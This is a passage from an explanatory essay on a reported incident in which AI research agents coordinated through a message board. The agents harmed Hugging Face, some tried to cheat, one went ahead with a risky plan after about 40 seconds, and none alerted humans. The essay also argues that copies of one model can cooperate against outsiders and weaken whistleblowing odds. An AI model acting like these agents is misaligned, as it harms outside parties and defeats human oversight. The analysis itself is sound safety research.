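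The agents cooperated with one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding of the kind Olson would have predicted. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, sometimes after others had pressed them to keep a promise. The group's norms occasionally protected outsiders too. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent complied. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

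This resembles the narrow-circle reading more than the weak-motive one, because the agents treated each other well and Hugging Face badly. But OpenAI says it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and they may have applied that training in a setting where it did harm. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that they felt loyalty.

### Why copies are not a crowd of strangers

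Two copies of a model in similar circumstances will often respond to a temptation in the same way, while two strangers may not. In the earlier helping game, a player who helps loses 1 and the other player gains 4. Suppose a copy plays once against another copy and expects it to make the same choice with probability r. If it helps, it can expect 3r − (1 − r), or 4r − 1. If it refuses, it can expect 4(1 − r). Helping looks better when r is above 0.625, even though the two will never meet again and neither knows the other's record. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to help, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If models reason this way, copies could cooperate easily without the ties or records that people need, including in ways that harm outsiders.

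Similarity also removes a protection that large organisations usually have, which is that someone is likely to report wrongdoing. Suppose 700 employees learn of a plan to attack another company, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. If 700 copies all make the same decision, the chance of a report is still 1 per cent. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they see different messages and have different tasks. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None did so, and at least one agent remarked that reporting wasn't its task. Köbis and colleagues found that machines obeyed dishonest instructions more often than people did, which also suggests that this protection is lost.

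A developer could run several different models together, hoping that one would object when the others didn't. This would help less if they had all learned from similar data. Also, two different models among the July agents worked together without difficulty.

Researchers can't use simulations to estimate how likely another such incident is. The simulated agents choose from a short list of moves, so they can't take an action the researchers didn't provide, such as setting up their own message board. The money isn't real, and a model may recognise a public goods game from its training data. A group of 200 copies is also a sample of only one model, so running the game again makes the estimate for that model more precise but provides little evidence about the next model.

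The July incident avoids some of these problems but has others. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and nobody ran the same agents without the message board for comparison. Some agents had begun trying to cheat before they found the board, so the group can't have been the only cause. METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. METR's agreement with the company also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which it says could take weeks or months.
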